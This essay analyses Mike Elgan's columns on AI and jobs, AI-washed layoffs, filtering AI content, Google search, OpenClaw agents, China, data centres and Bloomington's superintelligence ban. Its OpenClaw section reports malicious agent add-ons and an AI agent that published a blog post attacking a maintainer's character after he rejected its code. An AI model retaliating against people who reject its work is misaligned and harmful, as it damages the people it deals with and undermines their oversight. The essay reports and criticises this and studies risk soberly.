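Elgan is optimistic about employment. In *AI is like a machine gun for your mind*, posted on his blog on 11 March 2026, he compares today's executives with Richard Gatling, who patented a hand-cranked gun in 1862. Gatling reasoned that if one man could fire as many bullets as a hundred, armies could be smaller and fewer men would die. Instead, Elgan writes, 3.7 million soldiers fought in the American Civil War, 65 million in the First World War and 127 million in the Second. He likewise expects that with AI, companies will expect more from each employee and total output will rise. He also expects a company that cuts its staff to lose to a competitor that keeps them and produces twice as much.

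He is right about Gatling, who gave this explanation himself in an 1877 letter. His troop figures are less reliable. Most estimates for the Civil War are nearer 3 million, and 127 million is the top of the range for the Second World War. More importantly, he compares one country's civil war with wars that mobilised much of the world. Within the United States, roughly 10% of the population served in the Civil War, under 5% in the First World War and about 12% in the Second.

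Elgan concedes that other factors mattered, and they probably mattered more than the gun. Conscription and railways had given Europe armies of millions by 1914, when a British battalion of about 1,000 men went to war with two machine guns. Gatling's prediction looks better over the full 160 years than over the first 80. The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945 and now has about 1.3 million on active duty, each with far more firepower.

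A deeper problem with the analogy is that a government at war can conscript soldiers and tax people to pay for them, but a company has to find customers. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make 10 units a week, and AI doubles that to 20. The company then needs one worker for every 20 units it sells a week.

| Weekly sales after AI | Workers needed | Change in jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (unchanged) | 50 | −50 |
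| 1,500 | 75 | −25 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 3,000 | 150 | +50 |

Employment rises only if unit sales grow by a larger factor than output per worker. If wages are the main cost and the price falls by half, unit sales must more than double, so customers must spend more on the product in total.

Elgan is describing what a single company should do. Even with competition, the result for workers as a group depends on whether the market grows. Two such companies might share a market of 2,000 units. One halves its staff, while the other keeps all 100 workers, doubles its output to 2,000, cuts its price and takes every customer. The company that cut jobs is crushed, as Elgan predicts, but the industry now employs 100 people instead of 200.

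Demand sometimes grows a great deal when automation makes a product cheaper. The economist James Bessen has shown that machines replaced 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, while the number of weavers rose because people bought so much more cloth. Once people had enough cloth, further automation cut jobs. Farming is a less encouraging example, since people don't eat twice as much when food is cheap. In the Koetsier interview, Elgan lists farm machinery among many false alarms about jobs, but farmers' children mostly found work in other industries.

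His better argument is therefore about new industries. He told Koetsier that nobody with an early mobile phone foresaw influencers, and that human contact will become more valuable as machines become more common. The economist Alex Imas similarly expects a "relational sector" to grow. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gives the example of baristas, who are more numerous than ever even though home espresso machines are everywhere. Elgan was more cautious in the interview than on his blog. He called it "unreliable" to claim that AI won't raise unemployment, and preferred to say that nobody has good grounds for predicting that it will.

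### Layoffs and AI-washing

On the blog, Elgan attributed recent layoffs to inflation, tariffs and market uncertainty, and wrote that he hadn't seen "one shred of evidence" that AI was the cause. He told Koetsier that chief executives blame AI because it makes them look like geniuses rather than people who hired too many staff.

His main example, the payments company Block, fits well. When Block cut 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, co-founder Jack Dorsey credited AI. But Small (2026) pointed out in *Jack Dorsey Laid Off 4,000 People, Blaming ‘AI Innovation.’ Critics Blame ‘AI-Washing.’* that Block had grown from 3,835 employees in 2019 to 12,430 in 2022, and that its shares had fallen 40% since early 2025. Even Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and has reason to promote AI, has said that AI-washing happens, according to Fortune (2026).

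Official filings also support Elgan. In March 2025 New York added a box about AI to the notices that companies must file before large layoffs. According to an essay quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, more than 160 companies filed notices in the first full year and none ticked the box. Companies may have avoided it because they feared bad publicity, but several large employers openly credited AI in front of investors.

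Some companies cut jobs to help pay for AI, which is neither AI-washing nor replacement. University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (2026) distinguishes these cuts from those that AI makes possible, and gives Meta as an example. Meta has committed $600 billion to building data centres and hiring AI researchers, and in April 2026 it announced 8,000 job cuts. Those people might still have their jobs if Meta weren't spending so much on AI, even if no chatbot is doing their work. *The AI tech job slaughter gets real* (2026), a Computerworld column of 27 May, attributes 47.9% of 37,638 tech job cuts that year to AI, but it counts both kinds together, so the figure is a poor measure of how many people AI has replaced. LeadDev reports that employers across the US economy attributed nearly 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, under 5% of the roughly 1.2 million they announced.

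The best evidence against Elgan is about people companies never hired. Collie (2026) cites a Stanford study which found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% since late 2022. The study, by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, came out in August 2025, seven months before Elgan's post. Using payroll records, it found a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, even after allowing for shocks that hit a whole company. Tariffs or inflation should hurt a company's other staff too, so they don't easily explain this pattern. The end of the pandemic hiring boom might explain part of it, if companies cut back first on junior programmers, but the study is still more than a shred of evidence.

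Broader figures show much less damage. Machine Learning Times quotes an Anthropic report that found no systematic increase in unemployment since late 2022 among workers highly exposed to AI. The two findings are compatible, because a graduate who takes a job outside software isn't unemployed. The Spectator Australia's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026) cites a European Central Bank study of 5,000 companies, which found that those using AI were 4% more likely to hire, though growing companies may be quicker to adopt it. According to *AI's Impact On Your Workforce Strategy*, IBM's chief executive said in 2023 that AI could replace 7,800 jobs, but the company now plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States.

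Some employers have also found that they cut too many jobs. *Fired by AI Rehired by Reality* (2026) describes companies that rehired people for work requiring judgement or complicated dealings with customers. But it concludes that AI is still reducing workforces in many industries, so the rehiring supports Elgan less than he suggested to Koetsier.

His prediction that companies will expect more of each worker already has some support. Harvard Business Review's *AI Doesn't Reduce Work* (2026) describes an eight-month study in which AI tools consistently made work more intense. But this means companies can also raise output by having the same people work harder, without hiring more.

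Elgan also wrote in March that he saw no evidence of AI raising productivity in general. Machine Learning Times similarly observes that spending on data centres is soaring but productivity hasn't kept pace. If AI were letting companies across the economy do the same work with far fewer people, output per worker should have jumped. But a large gain confined to software could easily be hidden in the economy-wide average, and software is also where young workers have fared worst.

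## What Elgan asks of companies and governments

Elgan advises writers and office workers on what they can do for themselves, but when he writes about the internet, he wants companies to act too. In his September 2025 Computerworld column on the AI internet, he called for tools that would let people block AI-made content.

### Blocking AI content

Elgan repeated the proposal later that year in a column that survives in Briefly's *The world is split between AI sloppers and stoppers*. He says users should ask for blocking tools, and websites should identify AI content and offer to hide it. He thinks this should suit everyone, because people who enjoy AI content could still see all of it.

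He argues that the need is urgent because of the scale of AI content. The September column, as Briefly excerpted it, describes Inception Point AI, a company that has created more than 5,000 podcast shows with over 50 artificial hosts. It also reports that roughly 74% of new online content is made with the help of AI or bots, and mentions predictions that the share will exceed 90% by the end of 2025. Elgan concludes that most internet content "is indeed bots and AI".

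That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The 74% matches a study by the marketing software company Ahrefs, which ran 900,000 new web pages through an AI detector in April 2025. About 72% of the pages mixed human and AI writing, and only 2.5% were purely AI. Elgan's later column uses a lower figure, 52% of online articles, which matches a study by the marketing firm Graphite. Graphite found that the AI share had been roughly level for a year, and that humans wrote 86% of the articles ranking in Google's results. There is a lot of AI text online, but people come across less of it than Elgan's figures suggest.

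A filter could remove much of the slop, but it would miss most of the careful fakes, which are more dangerous. On a site with 1,000 articles, 520 of them AI-made, a detector might catch 97% of the AI articles and wrongly flag 2% of the human ones. Readers who switched the filter on would then see about 16 AI articles and 470 human ones, losing 10 human articles. But in the experiment described earlier, a detector caught only 3% of the output from models trained to imitate particular authors. If all the site's AI articles came from such models, about 504 would get through at that rate. Bulk publishers may not bother with such training while slop is cheap and profitable without it.

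Pages that mix human and AI work are harder to filter. A strict filter might hide Elgan's own column on typing, since he checked it with AI tools. Companies have partly done what he asked by letting users reduce AI content, though not remove it entirely. Pinterest added such a control for images in some categories in October 2025, and TikTok announced a similar one the next month.

### Search and disinformation

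Elgan complains that Google has stopped giving people what they ask for. In two blog posts from August 2026, he describes searching Google News for American stories from the past week and getting Instagram posts, foreign sites and articles that were months old. Putting a phrase in quotation marks brings up social media, and removing them brings up unrelated news. He blames Google's distraction with AI, comparing the company to Forrest Gump, who jumps off his boat when he sees a friend on shore and lets the boat crash into the dock. The posts show that the product has got worse for one experienced user, but blaming AI is a guess.

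Elgan makes a larger accusation in the title of his 23 May 2026 newsletter issue, *How Google betrayed the web*. Publishers who say this usually mean that Google answers questions with AI summaries of their articles and sends them fewer readers. The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Google may show summaries more often for questions that a sentence can answer, which could explain part of the gap.

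Publishers can respond by shutting AI systems out, but this has drawbacks too. The internet company Cloudflare holds that a site's instructions to automated crawlers should also bind an AI tool that fetches a page because a user asked about it. Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* objects that this breaks how the web works. Elgan's filter avoids the problem because it changes what a reader sees without stopping anyone from reading a site.

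Elgan blames both government and readers for disinformation. He titled his September 2025 newsletter issue *Understanding America's disinformation capitulation*. The title fits that year's events. The Trump administration had disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence in February and closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation in April. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the closure by saying that the office had censored Americans. The office's predecessor had given a grant to a group that also rated American news sites as risky for advertisers, although the grant was for work abroad. Whether the closures were a capitulation depends largely on how much foreign disinformation the offices had stopped, which is hard to measure.

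In a blog post of 1 March 2026, Elgan instead blames a world full of lies on people who "choose bad media and bad sources of information". He lists Fox News, RT and China's Global Times as bad, and the BBC, Mother Jones, The Wall Street Journal and National Review as good. The good list includes conservative publications, so it isn't simply a list of outlets he agrees with. He says only the best media can save people from the worst. But readers can choose well only if they can find good sources, and his own posts about Google News describe a skilled reader failing to find them. On 5 March he wrote that blocking information is a harder problem than finding it.

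Elgan applied his standards to his own side in the free issue of 12 October 2026, where he corrected a story about Ukraine that pleased Trump's critics. In the opening listed on Reletter, the story begins with Trump's promise to end the war on his first day back in office, then moves to Ukrainian drones blowing something up. In the headline, Elgan denies that the strikes wiped out Russian disinformation on social media. He is a harsh critic of Trump, so he had a political reason to leave the story alone. An AI filter would also miss this kind of falsehood if people wrote and shared it themselves.

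### OpenClaw and responsibility for agents

An AI agent acts on someone's behalf, so its mistakes can do more damage than a bad article. Elgan's Computerworld column of 6 February 2026 is about OpenClaw, a free AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025 under another name. It runs on the owner's computer. The owner sends a request through an app such as WhatsApp, and OpenClaw passes it to a language model, which chooses the next step. OpenClaw carries out that step, for example by reading email, running a command or filling in a web form, and sends the result back to the model. It can also run on a schedule, without a new request.

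Elgan's subtitle describes "one man's vibe-coding session" that became a reckless global experiment "where nobody's accountable". Vibe-coding means letting AI write a program from plain descriptions, often without checking the code closely. Steinberger had told an interviewer that he ships code he doesn't read. The headline's claim that people are taking orders from bots had some basis, because a website called RentAHuman had just started letting AI agents hire people for errands.

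Legally, it is too strong to say that "nobody" is responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. A court would probably also hold the owner of an OpenClaw agent responsible if the owner could be identified and shown to have been careless.

Elgan is closer to the truth in practice. Steinberger gives the program away under a licence that disclaims liability. Companies such as Anthropic supply the model but don't control the owner's computer. Strangers write many of the add-ons, and in early February the security firm Koi found 341 malicious ones among 2,857. Someone whose agent installs one of these may not have done anything they would recognise as careless.

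A few days after the column, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. When the volunteer Scott Shambaugh rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking his character. Shambaugh didn't know who ran the agent, and the operator came forward only later, anonymously. Existing law is of little use to someone in his position. A rule tying each agent to a traceable person or company would help, but it would also end anonymity for harmless users.

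On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a foundation would take over OpenClaw. The foundation can fix the software without taking responsibility for what each owner's copy does.

### China

Elgan has written about China both as a threat and as a competitor. His November 2025 newsletter issue was titled *We should kill Chinese kill switches*. A kill switch disables a device remotely. Shortly before, the Oslo transport operator Ruter had reported that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could access the battery and power controls of its electric buses through a mobile connection and in theory stop them. That report may have prompted the title.

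Ruter found no sign that Yutong had misused the connection, which exists for software updates and diagnostics. Many Western cars have a similar one. The danger is that the Chinese government could order a company to use it in a crisis. Banning Chinese products would remove that risk, but replacing them is expensive. Ruter said it could take a bus offline by removing its SIM card. If a buyer can disconnect a device and still run it safely, there is little need for a ban, but power equipment that depends on remote control is a harder case.

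In *Let's compete with China on AI social impact* (4 October 2026), Elgan questions the race with China for AI supremacy. He says in the free opening that Washington and Silicon Valley are "obsessed" with winning it, and quotes someone boasting that America is ahead. Only paying subscribers can read the rest.

China acted first on two of Elgan's concerns. It began requiring labels on AI-generated content on 1 September 2025, a few weeks before he asked American companies to identify such content voluntarily. In December 2025 its internet regulator proposed rules for AI companions, including a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. But China's government censors the internet, and labels that help readers can also help officials trace who made something. An American version would have to inform readers without making that tracing easier.

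A contest over social impact would also need a way to measure success. Trust in AI is a poor measure because people may trust something that harms them. The communications firm Edelman found in 2025 that 72% of people in China trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States, but Chinese respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster. Loneliness, children's learning and losses to fraud would be better measures. People who care most about the race for supremacy would reply that social impact matters little if a rival gains a decisive military advantage. Elgan's alternative is more attractive if a lead in AI is temporary or brings little power over other countries.

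### Data centres

In the free opening of *Data centers are theft*, the paid issue of 23 September 2026, Elgan calls the construction boom the big new issue of the political season. The paywall hides what he thinks is stolen and from whom.

The boom's projects include Stratos, which Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture* describes as a planned complex of about 60 buildings on 40,000 acres in Utah. At full capacity it would use an estimated 9 gigawatts of electricity, twice what the whole state uses now.

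Data centres face opposition from the left and the right. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new ones in December 2025. *Almonds feed a people AI feeds a machine*, in the conservative outlet The Blaze, attacks subsidies and the use of eminent domain, the government's power to force owners to sell their land. The opponents' best argument is that the public bears costs for projects whose profits go to a few companies. *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (2026), on Schneier on Security, takes this furthest, calling the concentration of wealth and power in technology companies the greatest existential risk facing society. It treats opposition to data centres as only a starting point and plays down the climate objection, because heating buildings produces 10% of global carbon emissions and uses far more energy than AI.

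The writer Andy Masley, on the other side, argues that demand for data centres is real and that they should be allowed by default if they obey local rules. Neighbours distrust them partly because they can't see who uses them, but people depend on strangers they never see for most of what they buy. Masley thinks that making everything local and visible would leave everyone poorer. His argument is a good answer to people who simply think AI is silly, but a weaker one to the complaint about costs, because local rules may not decide who pays for a power line.

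A data centre can raise or lower household electricity bills, depending on its contract. Suppose a utility with a million household customers spends $200 million a year on new lines and power stations to serve one. If the data centre pays $150 million, the other $50 million adds $50 a year to each household's bill. If it pays $230 million, the extra $30 million helps cover the existing grid and each household saves $30 a year.

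Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's auditors reported in December 2024 that data centres were then paying their full share of costs, but estimated that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040. The state gave up $928 million in tax in one year to attract the industry.

A higher electricity bill comes closest to theft of these costs, because households can't choose another grid. A tax break may be a terrible bargain, but elected legislators agreed to it, and owners whose property is taken by eminent domain are compensated. The dispute in any one place is therefore about whether the company must pay for the equipment built for it, and keep paying if it leaves early, which voters can't judge while the contracts are secret.

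In November 2026, the Minneapolis council failed to override Mayor Jacob Frey's veto of data-centre regulations and then moved to fast-track new ones, CBS News reports in *After mayor rejects Minneapolis data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step*.

### Banning superintelligence

The Midwestern city in *Can superintelligent AI be banned?*, the paid issue of 14 October 2026, is almost certainly Bloomington, Indiana. In June, its council passed a non-binding resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by nine votes to none. The City of Bloomington summarises it as a call for a moratorium on developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, until it is guaranteed to align with human values.

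The measure that followed, an ordinance passed by the Bloomington Common Council, would be law. It prohibits distributing or deploying superintelligence within city limits, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor. Its sponsor, councilmember Dave Rollo, intends it as a temporary measure until the state or federal government acts. According to Sandweiss (2026), in *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, the ordinance defines superintelligence as technology "vastly outperforming any human" in measures of intelligence and improving itself autonomously.

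The council passed the ordinance 7–0 on 4 November, three weeks after Elgan's issue, with two members absent. Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it on 19 November. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that Thomson doubted the city had the authority to regulate the technology or could enforce a ban without monitoring private digital activity, and that she feared the ban would discourage investors. Rollo had anticipated such concerns at a council meeting the evening before the veto, saying that the ban had nothing to do with the AI that local businesses and Indiana University use. The council's first chance to override the veto, which requires six of its nine votes, was on 2 December.

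Elgan opens his issue by stating that "the consensus is that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity". Surveys support a weaker claim. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome that bad at at least 10%, yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while forecasters with strong records on other subjects put it at 0.38%.

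Most of these researchers agree with Elgan if "could" means only that the chance isn't negligible, but a reader who takes him to mean that experts expect a catastrophe will be misled. The surveys are a few years old. Their estimates also cover futures in which nobody builds superintelligence, so the same researchers would presumably give higher figures if they assumed that someone does.

Researchers could agree about the danger and still disagree about a ban. In a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about 70% opposed halting research on general intelligence until people could fully control it. But supporters of a ban don't need a consensus that disaster is likely, because a 5% chance of losing everything would be intolerable in any other industry and nobody can undo the mistake. An open letter that the Future of Life Institute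 published in October 2025 therefore calls for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support.

Supporters also argue that technology can be stopped. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that American companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be, and that even hairdressers have to pass an exam in every state. The uranium example is much stronger, because an unlicensed hairdresser in one state doesn't endanger the others.

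Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that no realistic understanding of the technology supports the idea that machines may soon surpass people and wipe them out. It also argues that many of the proposed solutions are unrealistic and ineffectual, and recommends clear government standards that cost companies little to follow. The case against machines soon surpassing people is weaker than it was, because AI already outperforms most specialists at some mathematics and programming. But machines could surpass people without wanting to harm them, and the objection to the proposed solutions doesn't depend on how capable AI becomes.

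The Bloomington ordinance is vulnerable to that objection. Officials couldn't be sure that a system vastly outperforms every human until somebody had built it, probably in another state, and by then a fine from an Indiana city would hardly matter. The ordinance also bans distribution and deployment, while most of the danger Rollo describes would begin with development. Its practical value is in persuading others, which local leaders say they hope it will do. American cities that declared themselves nuclear-free in the 1980s had little effect on the arms race, but New Zealand's national law of 1987 kept nuclear-armed ships out of its ports.

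A national or international ban would need a warning sign that regulators can measure before a system becomes superintelligent. California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses the amount of computation in training, which can at least be counted. Huge data centres would also be hard to hide from inspectors. If building superintelligence continues to require them, governments could enforce a treaty by monitoring the data centres and the few companies that make the chips. If better methods let a small group build it with ordinary equipment, enforcement would require the kind of surveillance that worried Thomson, and a ban might stop only the developers who comply.
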